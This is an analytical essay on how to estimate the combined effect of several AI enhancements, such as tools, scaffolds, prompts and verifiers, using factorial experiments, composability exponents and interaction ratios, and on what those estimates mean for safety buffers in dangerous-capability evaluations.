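In *CTIFoundry*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two enhancements, separately and together, on defensive cybersecurity. An agent running on GPT-5.4 used public databases and reports to answer questions about known threats. One enhancement replaced the agent's plain command line with seven specialised search tools, and the other gave it written advice on how to investigate. Scores run from 0 to 1.

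| | Without advice | With advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 0.610 | 0.672 | 0.062 |
| Specialised tools | 0.746 | 0.829 | 0.083 |
| Effect of tools | 0.136 | 0.157 | **0.021** |

The interaction is the difference between the effect of advice with the tools and its effect without them, 0.083 − 0.062 = 0.021. The effect of the tools with advice exceeds their effect without it by the same amount. Cheng and colleagues call the combination super-additive because the combined effect, 0.219, is larger than the sum of the separate effects, 0.198.

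The average interaction of 0.021 has no reported margin of error, and it comes entirely from one of the nine tasks. The interaction is 0.367 on that task, which involves linking entries in different databases, and averages about −0.02 on the other eight. The tools and the advice may compound strongly on that one task, but the overall figure is poor evidence that they compound in general.

Applying the same arithmetic to the logarithms of compute-equivalent gains, instead of to scores, gives the logarithm of the interaction ratio. If the scaling curve is a straight line, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio equals the interaction in points divided by the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

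### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a study makes N runs, a quarter of them in each of the four conditions, and the results within each condition have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of A is the average score with A minus the average score without it, over all runs with and without B. Each average covers N/2 runs, so the standard error of the difference is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

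The interaction combines four averages, each covering only N/4 runs. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the estimated interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so estimating an interaction as large as the main effect with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, assumes that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. Estimating the interaction then takes 16 times as much data as estimating the main effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reached statistical significance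 would be more than three times too large on average.

Moderate overlap fits that assumption. If A adds 10 points alone and 6 when B is in place, its main effect is 8 and the interaction is −4. Interactions are easier to detect in extreme cases. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* (Jones, 2025) shows by simulation that an interaction is as easy to detect as the main effects when neither treatment works alone, as with the calculator and the training that teaches a model to use it. The same is true when the treatments duplicate each other completely. If A adds 10 points alone and nothing after B, its main effect is 5 and the interaction is −10, which is twice as large and so offsets the interaction's doubled standard error.

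These errors become large when an analyst converts them into compute. With 100 tasks per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is 10 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1 runs from about 0.1 to 10. With 800 tasks per condition, it runs from about 0.45 to 2.2. Using the same tasks in every condition should narrow both intervals, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

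### AlphaCode's six enhancements

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a test in which enhancements were added one at a time to a model with 1 billion parameters. The first five changed the fine-tuning or the labels supplied with each problem. The sixth, clustering, groups candidate programs that behave alike on generated inputs, so that the ten submissions differ. The table gives the share of problems solved after each addition.

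| Enhancement added | 1,000 candidates per problem | 1 million candidates per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Training to fill in hidden words | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Tempering (adjusting the model's output probabilities) | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Labels for problem type and difficulty | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| GOLD (a method from reinforcement learning) | 12.4% | 24.2% |
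| Clustering | 12.2% | 28.4% |

With 1,000 candidates, the correctness labels made the largest difference, 3.8 points. But the model already had three other enhancements, and the labels might have added more or less to the plain model. The series covers seven of the 64 possible combinations, in one of 720 possible orders. Only the first enhancement was measured on its own, so the results don't include the six separate gains needed to test their product.

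The ranking also depends on the number of candidates. Clustering made no clear difference with 1,000 candidates, but with a million it added 4.2 points, the largest improvement. The correctness labels then added only 0.8 points.

The last two rows do cross clustering with the number of candidates, for a model that already has the other five enhancements. The interaction is 28.4 − 24.2 − 12.2 + 12.4 = 4.4 points, which is large compared with the published confidence intervals. If the solve rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as it roughly did for AlphaCode, the combined compute-equivalent gain is larger than the product of the two separate gains. Clustering has more to choose from when the pool of candidates is larger.

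The interaction did not carry over to a larger model. On the same set of problems, clustering the 41-billion-parameter model's candidates added 4.1 points with 1,000 candidates and 2.4 points with a million, so the interaction was −1.7 points.

### METR's study of GPT-4 agents

In 2024 METR tested several GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and answering questions with a web browser. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a reward model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together these changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

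METR took this as some evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has had competent fine-tuning. This claim is about the conditional gain. METR never tried its full scaffold on the base model, so the study didn't measure the scaffold's isolated gain.

The only one of the four scores missing is the base model's score with the full scaffold. If it were 13%, the interaction would be 38 − 30 − 13 + 5 = 0, and the gains would multiply on a straight scaling curve. A score above 13% would mean that the gains overlap, and a score below 13% would mean that they compound. Either is plausible, because better tools might have made up for some of the missing training, or the base model might have been unable to use them.

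The step from 5% to 30% may also be too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and left out some kinds of task on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent had never succeeded. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so an unsuitable scaffold can easily lower a score.

### All 32 combinations of five components

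Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five agent scaffold components on 100 HotpotQA questions, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The components were instructions for planning, using search tools, keeping notes in memory, reasoning in a set structure and reflecting on each step. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

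| Model | Neither | Reflection | Tools | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.101 | 0.079 | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.094 |

On these figures, tools and reflection interfere with each other in the small model and compound in the large one. But each interaction is calculated from four scores from a single run of 100 questions. When Liu repeated the test ten times with the small model, tools alone averaged 0.233 instead of 0.284, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across the repeats.

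Tools and reflection also appear together with every mixture of the other three components. Averaged over all eight mixtures, their interaction is 0.003 for the small model and 0.011 for the large one, so the reversal almost disappears. An average could hide a real interaction that depends on a third component. Liu reports a possible three-way interaction between tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.004 to 0.352. Chance seems the simpler explanation for the reversal.

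The experiment also shows that testing only the full set of components can hide gains from some of them. On GSM8K, the small model solved 22% of problems with tools alone and 24% with all five components, but 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Planning and memory seem to have cancelled most of the gain from structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, Anthropic's more capable Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five, so the other four together made almost no difference for that model.

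Liu found that a statistical model with a fixed effect for each component predicted left-out combinations better than one that also included an interaction for every pair. This only weakly supports multiplying gains, because the tools account for most of the variation in scores, and a simple model could fit well even if some of the smaller effects interact. The agents without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer, so their near-zero scores are little evidence of what planning or memory would add to a plain model that could answer normally.

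### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Ten enhancements have 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen part of them, but some effects then cannot be separated from each other. A statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, explains the method with an example that tests four of the eight combinations of three factors. With three enhancements, one possible set of four is each enhancement alone and all three together.

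Suppose a plain model scores 40%. A and B each raise this to 50%, the two together raise it to 70%, and C does nothing. In this half of the design, C alone scores 40%, A alone and B alone each score 50%, and all three together score 70%. The average with C is 55% and the average without it is 50%, so C seems to add 5 points. Those points come from the interaction between A and B, which the design cannot separate from the effect of C.

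Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. At resolution III, as in this example, single effects are mixed with interactions between pairs of factors. At resolution IV, single effects can be separated from pair interactions, but some pair interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, single effects and pair interactions can all be separated, and pair interactions are mixed only with interactions among three or more factors. Researchers often use the lower resolutions to find out which factors matter. A test of the product needs at least resolution V, unless the researchers care about only a few pairs.

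For six enhancements, testing half of the 64 combinations can isolate pairwise interactions even better. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, a study of feedback on audits, tested six features in 32 combinations, so its pairwise interactions could be confused only with interactions among four features. The same design would work for AlphaCode's six enhancements. Watkins and Newbold describe a trial that tested seven parts of a therapy in 32 of the 128 possible combinations, but that design can separate only some of the pairwise interactions.

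A fractional design reduces the number of conditions to set up, but not the number of runs needed for a given precision. For example, 6,400 runs give about the same precision for a pairwise interaction whether they cover 32 combinations or all 64. A fractional design is therefore useful when every condition needs its own fine-tuned model, as most of AlphaCode's did. For prompts and scaffolds, a new combination takes almost no work to set up, so the full design is the better choice.

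### What an adequate experiment would need

A good test of the product would use one model family at several scales. The plain models should reach the combination's score, so that measuring the gain doesn't require extrapolating the scaling curve. If the combined gain could be as high as 100, the largest plain model needs at least 100 times the training compute of the enhanced model. Testing the combinations at two or three model sizes would also show whether the interaction changes with scale, as it did for AlphaCode's clustering.

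Every condition should have the same inference budget, including the tokens that verifiers and extra copies of the model use. METR's reward model roughly doubled the tokens for each step, because it had to read everything the agent wrote. AlphaCode's results suggest repeating the test at more than one budget.

Researchers should also spend equal effort tuning each condition. If they tune their prompts only for the full system, the gains measured in isolation will be too small and the enhancements will seem to compound. If they tune each enhancement alone and then combine them without further changes, the gains will seem to overlap. One way to equalise the effort is to allow each condition the same number of trial runs.

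The final tasks should not be used for that tuning. METR excluded tasks that it had used while developing its agents, and Cheng and colleagues fixed their prompts, tools and advice using a separate set of questions. This matters most in a large factorial experiment, because the best of 32 combinations on one set of questions will probably lead partly by luck.

The published results should include the raw score for every condition, the compute-equivalent gains and a confidence interval for the interaction. Other researchers could then use the raw scores to recalculate the ratio with a different scaling curve. An experiment with two enhancements, three model sizes and 800 tasks per condition would take 9,600 runs, plus the runs for the larger plain models.

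## Rules that discount the product

Nobody has run such an experiment for most combinations of enhancements, so an analyst usually has to estimate the combined gain from the isolated gains. The combined gain equals the largest isolated gain if the enhancements overlap completely, and the product of the isolated gains if they don't interact. Gains of 4 and 5 would give a combined gain between 5 and 20, unless the enhancements compound or interfere with each other.

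A simple way to discount the product of two gains is to raise the smaller one to a power between 0 and 1, called the composability exponent, before multiplying. In the earlier example with gains of 4 and 5, an exponent of 0 gives 5, the larger gain, and an exponent of 1 gives 20, the product. The combined gain of 12 corresponds to an exponent of 0.63, because 5 × 4^0.63 = 12.

The same exponent can give very different interaction ratios. If the smaller gain is g and the exponent is c, the ratio is g^(c − 1). An exponent of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.76 when the smaller gain is 2, 0.4 when it is 10 and 0.16 when it is 100. An analyst who uses one exponent for everything discounts large gains much more than small ones. That may be sensible if large published gains are less trustworthy, but large gains don't necessarily overlap more.

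### Exponents within a category

Lifland and colleagues used exponents of this kind in March 2024, in work for SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for assessing AI risk. They wanted to know how quickly new enhancements improve a model that its developer can no longer withdraw. They kept a running total for each of the five categories of enhancement and updated it with each enhancement in order of publication. For each update, they usually compared the new gain with the running total, raised the smaller to an exponent and multiplied the result by the larger.

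In the tools category, for example, the calculation starts with WebGPT's gain of 8. Memory retrieval has a gain of 2, but its exponent is 0.2 because it does much the same job as WebGPT. The total becomes 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer has a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, because it overlaps with WebGPT but adds some tools. The total becomes 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. Multiplying the three gains without exponents would have given 112.

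| Enhancement | Gain | Exponent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieval | 2 | 0.2 | Very similar to WebGPT |
| Toolformer | 7 | 0.3 | Overlaps with WebGPT, with some added tools |
| Chain of thought | 3 | 0.5 | Combines only partly with solved examples in the prompt |
| ReAct | 2 | 0.7 | Adds a fair amount to CodeT |
| Reflexion | 5 | 0.1 | Very similar to Parsel |
| Majority voting | 1.5 | 0.9 | Largely separate from the other enhancements |

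LATS had a gain of 20, more than the running total of 7 for scaffolding, so its exponent of 0.4 applies to the 7. The new total is 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44.

These exponents are guesses, but each one depends on what the enhancements do, which is the right kind of reason for a discount. For example, a second way of looking things up gets a low exponent, while a vote among answers gets a high one.

The gains in the table are guesses too. Lifland and colleagues wanted figures for an average task, so they lowered gains that came from a narrow set of benchmarks. They put WebGPT's gain at 20 for question answering, judged that it helped with about two of five kinds of task, and multiplied 20 by 2/5 to get 8. They call this method very naive. It can even turn a gain into a loss, because a gain of 2 on one kind of task in five would count as 0.4. Averaging the logarithms of the gains would be more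 consistent, since multiplying gains means adding their logarithms. A gain of 20 on two kinds of task and 1 on the other three would then average 20^0.4, or about 3.3.

The running total in the data category has an unexplained jump. It rises from 30 for InstructGPT to 134 in the next row, for a model that writes its own training puzzles. That row has an exponent of 0, so it should have left the total at 30. A missing entry for Minerva's fine-tuning might explain the jump. Minerva appeared between the two models, and Davidson and colleagues list it as a data enhancement. A gain of 20 with an exponent of 0.5 would bring the total to 30 × 20^0.5, or about 134. This is only a guess, since many other pairs of numbers would fit.

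### Combining the five categories

To combine the category totals, Lifland and colleagues sort them from largest to smallest, C0 to C4, and use a single constant, M:

combined gain = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

They set M at 0.6 because they reasoned that the combined gain should be at least as large as the largest category's gain, with diminishing returns from the other categories. The table works through the rule for their final totals.

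| Category | Total | Exponent | Factor after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The factors in the last column multiply to about 45,000. The undiscounted totals multiply to about 860 million, so the rule lowers the estimate by a factor of about 19,000.

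The exponents across categories depend only on rank, unlike those within categories. Tools get an exponent of 0.13 because they have the smallest total, even though a calculator or a search engine may overlap less with fine-tuning than a verifier does. Toolformer's gain is discounted once within its category and again across categories, so it raises the combined gain by only about 8%.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Two enhancements with gains of 10 each contribute 100 if they are in the same category and multiply fully there, but 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40, if they are in separate categories and there are no other enhancements. The categories overlap, so it is often unclear which one an enhancement belongs to.

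The rule also limits the combined gain. The exponents 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on always add up to less than 2.5, so the combined gain cannot exceed the largest gain raised to the power of 2.5, however many categories are added. If the largest gain is 169, the limit is about 370,000. In general the power is 1/(1 − M), which is 5 when M is 0.8. This limit on the power comes entirely from the choice of M, not from the model.

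### How much depends on M

Lifland and colleagues call M arbitrary. They chose it by weighing arguments for higher and lower values, trying a few combinations to see what looked roughly right, and drawing on their exponents within categories. Their arguments for a lower M were that combining many methods may cost too much, and that researchers publish gains from tasks on which their methods do well. Their argument for a higher M was the apparent success of LATS with ReAct, but that doesn't test whether the two gains multiply.

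M therefore has to allow for the compute needed to run the enhancements and for selective reporting, as well as for overlap. It would be better to keep these separate. Lifland and colleagues had already lowered many gains to allow for selective reporting when they adjusted them to an average task, so M may discount some gains for it a second time. M may also discount too little for compute. Lifland and colleagues meant to count only combinations that users could run within a compute limit, which they set for a single enhancement at about 100 times the compute needed to run the plain model. By their own figures, the verifier uses 200 times as much compute as a plain answer, and LATS about 160 times as much. Using the verifier to choose among 100 full LATS runs would far exceed the limit. They acknowledge that their exponents considerably overestimate the gain available at a fixed level of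 compute.

They also calculated how fast the combined gain had grown for four values of M. The table gives these growth rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), along with the combined gain that each value of M implies for the final category totals.

| Rule | Combined gain | Growth per year, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain alone | 169 | |
| M = 0.3 | about 1,200 | 0.6 |
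| M = 0.45 | about 5,700 | 0.8 |
| M = 0.6 | about 45,000 | 1 |
| M = 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 1.6 |
| Product | about 860 million | |

Lifland and colleagues consider all four values defensible. Moving M from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the combined gain by about 2,000. It also raises the growth rate from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, which over three years increases the forecast growth from a factor of about 60 to about 60,000. They ask readers not to take the trend too seriously, and the table shows how much it depends on M.

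If the jump from 30 to 134 in the data category were a mistake, the final data total would be about 38 instead of 169, and the combined gain with M = 0.6 would fall from 45,000 to about 19,000. Lowering M to 0.45 has a larger effect.

When M is below 1, the rule never gives more than the product, so it can't represent compounding. Raising M above 1 wouldn't help with enhancements that work only together, like the calculator and the training to use it, because each has a gain of 1 on its own, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. An analyst has to treat such a pair as one enhancement before applying the rule.

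### Shrinking every gain in proportion

Gundlach and colleagues needed a discount for a different reason. They had measured the combined gain from several improvements to training, found it smaller than the product, and wanted to say how much each improvement had contributed. They scaled the logarithms of the separate gains by the same proportion, so that the adjusted gains multiply to the measured total. This is equivalent to raising every gain to one exponent, k:

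k = log(measured combined gain) / log(product)

For the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9 and the product was 21.7, so the exponent k is about 0.67. For the four later components of the transformer, the measured gain was 1.33 and the product was 3.55, so k is only about 0.23. With k at 0.23, the gain from moving the normalisation step falls from 1.87 to 1.15, and the gain from the modern way of encoding word positions falls from 1.44 to 1.09.

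In their historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues apply the discount to the components whose gains do not change with scale. Together these account for a factor of about 2.6, close to the product of 1.33 for the four components and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. They took the factor of 2 from other studies and appear not to have discounted it. It may therefore be too high, but they had no measurement of how mixture-of-experts interacts with the other components.

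This method has an advantage over choosing M by judgement because the exponent is measured. But the exponent varies a great deal even within this one study. The measured gains depend on whether the researchers compared fitted scaling curves or individual training runs.

| Comparison | Product | Gain from fitted curves | k | Gain from individual runs | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four later components | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
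| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 0.67 | 5.9 | 0.58 |

The four components need a larger discount with fitted curves than with individual runs. Applying these exponents to the five category totals of Lifland and colleagues would give a combined gain anywhere from about 100 to about 10 million. The lowest figure is below 169, the gain from the data category alone. An exponent of 0.67 would give about a million, over 20 times the result with M = 0.6.

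Measurements on larger models would have changed the exponent k again. At 2017 compute levels, the gain over the LSTM was about 77, above the product of 21.7, so k would be about 1.4.

The transformer components also allow a rough test of the rule with M = 0.6. The three largest of the separately measured gains, 1.87, 1.44 and 1.17, combine under the rule to about 2.5. That is close to the 2.7 from individual runs and nearly double the 1.33 from fitted curves. The rule could not have produced 1.33, because its result is never smaller than the largest gain. The test is weak, though, because gains from ablations, like the 1.87, may be larger than isolated gains.

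Proportional shrinking applies the same exponent to every gain. This exactly corrects for an undertrained baseline on a straight scaling curve, because such a baseline raises every measured gain to the same power. It is less suited to overlap, which can reduce some gains more than others. For example, if two search tools duplicate each other while a calculator keeps its full gain, a common exponent would discount the calculator too much and the second search tool too little.

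### Judging the overlap of each pair

Road engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how many crashes two safety measures will prevent together. *Estimating the Combined Effect of Multiple Countermeasures* (Gross, 2025) sets out a procedure for choosing between rules. Engineers multiply the expected number of crashes by a factor for each measure, so a factor of 0.80 means 20% fewer crashes. The best option is a factor measured for the combination. Without one, the engineer asks whether the two measures would prevent the same crashes.

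If the two measures overlap completely, the engineer counts only the stronger one. If they don't overlap, the engineer adds their reductions. If they partly overlap, the engineer multiplies their factors and raises the result to the power of the stronger measure's factor, unless the stronger measure alone would prevent more crashes. In Gross's example, a central turning lane has a factor of 0.80 and reducing the number of driveways has a factor of 0.89. The combined factor is (0.80 × 0.89)^0.80, or about 0.76, which is a 24% reduction in crashes, compared with 20% for the turning lane alone and 29% for the plain product.

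Analysts can't apply the formula to compute-equivalent gains, but they can use two parts of the procedure. First, the engineer decides how much to discount by looking at which crashes each measure prevents, and an analyst could do the same with the questions a model gets right with each enhancement. This would often require no new experiment, only the results for individual questions. Second, adding another helpful measure never reduces the estimated benefit. The same safeguard would raise the lowest of the estimates above from 100 to 169.

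Gross suggests combining only two or three of these factors. The total of Lifland and colleagues combines at least sixteen enhancements.

### A ceiling set by the model

Exponents reduce each enhancement's contribution, but the total gain may also have a limit. Davidson and colleagues suggested studying whether there is a ceiling on how much enhancements can improve a model, however many a developer applies.

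Lifland and colleagues, for example, argue that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They conclude that the combined gain for GPT-2 on this task must be less than 10,000, roughly the ratio between the two models' training compute. This argument does not depend on any assumption about how enhancements interact. If no combination lets the smaller model match the larger one, and models without enhancements keep improving with compute, the gain must be less than the ratio of their training compute.

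With M = 0.6, their own rule gives 45,000, which exceeds this limit. Only values of M below about 0.5 bring the total under 10,000. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the 45,000 is for an average task and includes gains measured on much larger models than GPT-2. But the rule doesn't adjust for the model, so it would give GPT-2 the same total as any other. Since some enhancements do little for small models, many of the sixteen gains would probably be close to 1 for GPT-2.

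The ceiling argument rests on intuition. It is persuasive for GPT-2 because the gap to GPT-4 is so wide. It would be much less persuasive for two models whose training compute differs by a factor of 10, because several enhancements each have a larger gain than that. For a leading model, there may be no larger plain model to compare it with. The limit is also much looser on tasks where extra training compute barely improves the score.

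### Working with scores instead

By the end of their project, Lifland and colleagues had come to doubt the measure that their rule combines. They tentatively recommend that future work focus on raw performance, especially over long periods, because compute-equivalent gains are hard to interpret and can mislead. One reason is that very large gains have no clear meaning. A gain of 45,000 for GPT-3 means that the enhanced model performs like a plain model trained with about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. It isn't obvious whether that plain model's developers would only use more chips or could also adjust their training methods, and the size of the gain depends on which is assumed.

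SaferAI has since moved in this direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, including Campos, 2025) describes a method that links benchmark results directly to estimates of risk. For each of about five difficulty levels, experts estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step of an attack using a model that can solve every task on a benchmark up to that level. An evaluator could test a model with all its enhancements in place and use the result, without calculating a gain for any of them.

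Forecasting the effect of enhancements that nobody has yet combined would still require a rule, but the choice of rule affects scores less than it affects compute-equivalent gains. In the earlier example, two enhancements each raise a score from 40% to 60%. Together they raise it to 60% if they overlap completely and to 80% if their points add. On a straight scaling curve, the combined compute-equivalent gain is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

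Scores have the opposite problem near the top of a benchmark, where even a large improvement can add only a point or two. Murray and colleagues therefore choose benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

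## Whether the product is a cautious estimate of risk

Analysts who doubt that gains multiply may still use the product because it seems cautious. Davidson and colleagues expected the true combined gain to be well below the product, so the product should overstate what a model could do. Whether overstating is cautious depends on the decision the estimate will inform.

### Which error is the safe one

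Suppose a developer wants to know whether outsiders could make a model dangerous by enhancing it. If the developer overstates the combined gain, it may add unnecessary safeguards, but if it understates the gain, it may release a model that someone can use to cause serious harm. Overstating is therefore the cautious error, and the product of the individual gains will overstate the combined gain whenever the enhancements overlap.

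But the product is not an upper bound, because it is too low for enhancements that work only together and leaves out any that the analyst has not thought of. Davidson and colleagues suspected that majority voting and picking the best of several answers were one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They expected further progress from tools, fine-tuning data, prompts and agent designs, where researchers had already improved on earlier techniques several times.

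Ordinary benchmarks may also fail to measure the enhancement that matters most. Davidson and colleagues mention a research agent that other scientists connected to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. An evaluator who multiplied gains from mathematics and coding tests would learn very little about what that hardware lets the agent do.

Overstating the combined gain becomes the dangerous error when a developer claims that its tests have brought out most of a model's capability. Suppose the developer's tests use two enhancements, each with a gain of 3 on its own, and the developer thinks a skilled outsider could reach a combined gain of 12. If the developer assumes its tests achieved the product, 9, the outsider would seem able to improve on them by a factor of only about 1.3. But if the two enhancements overlap completely, the tests achieved a gain of only 3, and the outsider could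 improve on them by a factor of 4.

People who rely on an enhanced model for protection face the same danger. A company might use one to find flaws in its software before attackers do. If the enhancements overlap, the product will be too high, and the model will miss flaws that the company expected it to find.

### A generous product behind a small total

Gundlach and colleagues used a product to argue that the total gain from better training algorithms was much smaller for small models than earlier estimates suggested. The components they tested had a measured combined gain of 7.9 over the LSTM. They multiplied this by rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

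7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 75.8

An earlier study estimated that the improvement between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 22,000, which is about 290 times the total of 75.8 given by multiplying the four factors. If the factors overlap, the true total is below 75.8 and the gap is even wider, so overstating the total is the cautious error for this argument. Compounding would narrow the gap, but an interaction ratio of 10 would still leave a factor of 29 unexplained.

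Their narrower claim, that the total at small scales is under 100, has much less room for error. An interaction ratio above 1.3 would make it false. The claim also depends on the combined gain of 7.9, which they measured directly. If they had used 21.7, the product of the separate gains, the total would have been about 208.

A low product becomes the cautious choice when Gundlach and colleagues try to explain the 22,000 at the scale of 2023 models, because a high one would make their explanation look better than it is. They left out the figures for datasets and tokenizers, which they considered highly uncertain, and reached 3,360, a factor of 6.5 short. Including those figures, 3 and 1.6, would have raised the product to about 16,000 and closed most of the gap.

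### A buffer of four and two gains of three

A safety buffer is the margin between the capability at which protective measures start and the capability judged dangerous. Suppose the buffer is a factor of 4 in compute, and danger begins at the capability of a plain model trained with some amount of compute. The developer then applies protective measures to any model that performs at least as well as a plain model trained with a quarter of that amount. A model just below this threshold gets no extra protection.

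Suppose two enhancements become available, each with an isolated gain of 3. The table shows what happens to the model just below the line.

| Assumption | Combined gain | Does a buffer of 4 hold? | Gain still to come if the test already included one enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Exponent of 0.6 on one gain | 5.8 | No | 1.9 |
| Product | 9 | No | 3 |
| Compounding, with an interaction ratio of 1.5 | 13.5 | No | 4.5 |

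The model stays below the dangerous level only if the interaction ratio is 0.44 or less. For the four later transformer components, Gundlach and colleagues found a ratio of 0.37 with fitted curves and 0.76 with individual training runs. Even a controlled experiment might therefore fail to show whether this buffer is wide enough.

An evaluator can depend less on the assumption by testing the model with one enhancement already in place, as the last column shows. The test then captures that enhancement's gain, and the buffer has to cover only what the other one adds. A factor of 4 is enough under complete overlap, the exponent of 0.6 and the product. It is too small only if the combined gain exceeds the product by more than a third.

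The buffer also shrinks as people find new enhancements. At the growth rates that Lifland and colleagues estimated, 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, new enhancements would use up a fourfold buffer in about four and a half to 12 months. If a developer retested its model every three months with the latest techniques, the growth between tests would be 1.4 to 2.5 times, which the buffer could absorb. The growth rates are rough and come from enhancements published up to 2023, so this calculation is more an illustration than a forecast for the next few years.

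### The case for the product

One argument for using the product is that a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 100 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Protection is then justified whenever the chance that the model could become dangerous is above about 1%.

This is a good argument for caution, but not for using the product in particular. The evaluator needs a figure that the true gain has only a 1% chance of exceeding, and the product may be too low for that. Suppose the buffer is 10 instead of 4, and the evaluator sees a 5% chance that the two enhancements compound to 13.5. The product of 9 is below the buffer, so an evaluator who relied on it would leave the model unprotected, even though the chance of danger is five times the level at which protection is justified. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false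 alarm, a 5% chance would not justify protection. The right margin depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on the evaluator's uncertainty, and the product reflects neither.

The case for the product is stronger when the developer can no longer control the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, restrict features and limit how often they call it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring could reduce the need for both safety buffers and exhaustive testing. None of these measures works on a stolen copy, or on a model whose weights (its learned parameters) the developer has published. Outsiders can keep adding enhancements to such models for years.

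High running costs may not stop a thief from using every enhancement together. Combining the verifier with chain of thought, for example, might cost 2,000 times as much as a plain answer, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of users but much less to someone who needs only one working answer. Davidson and colleagues note that inference for a single use typically costs very little, so a limit on running costs that suits a commercial service could be far too low for a serious attacker.

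### False alarms and unusable figures

The main practical objection is that products of many gains become too large to guide a decision. If Lifland and colleagues' undiscounted total of 860 million applied to GPT-2, the enhanced model would match a plain one trained with 86,000 times GPT-4's compute. A rule that gives this result would mark every language model since 2019 as possibly dangerous, so it couldn't help anyone decide which models to guard.

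Defenders of the product can answer that an evaluator doesn't have to multiply every published gain, and could instead multiply only two or three, all measured on the kind of task that matters, and lower the result if it implied something absurd. This makes the figure usable, but it is then cautious mostly because of the evaluator's judgement about which gains to include.

False alarms have costs too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the company's strong safeguards against biological misuse among the measures that were very costly commercially. He also says the company had seen worrying results in trials and had blocked possible attempts at misuse, so it was responding to more than a forecast. A developer that bore similar costs for one harmless model after another would have a strong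 incentive to relax its thresholds, and might then miss a dangerous model.

The force of this objection depends on what happens when an estimate passes the threshold. If the developer only runs more tests, a false alarm takes some staff time and computing, and an estimate that errs high is easy to defend. If the developer stops a release, it has good reason to measure the enhancements' combined gain before acting on the product of their separate gains.

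### What evaluators and companies do

Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and to treat the result as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. A developer can allow for those later gains by starting protective measures at a lower level of capability. METR has also recommended a margin to cover improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests and improvements outsiders might make, especially with stolen weights.

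Neither recommendation requires multiplying gains, because a test of the whole system already reflects any overlap or compounding among today's enhancements. The margin then has to cover only the enhancements that people add later.

A developer can build the margin into the pass mark of a test. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and considered the model over the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. This lowers the odds of success a model needs on each task by a factor of 9, compared with requiring success half the time.

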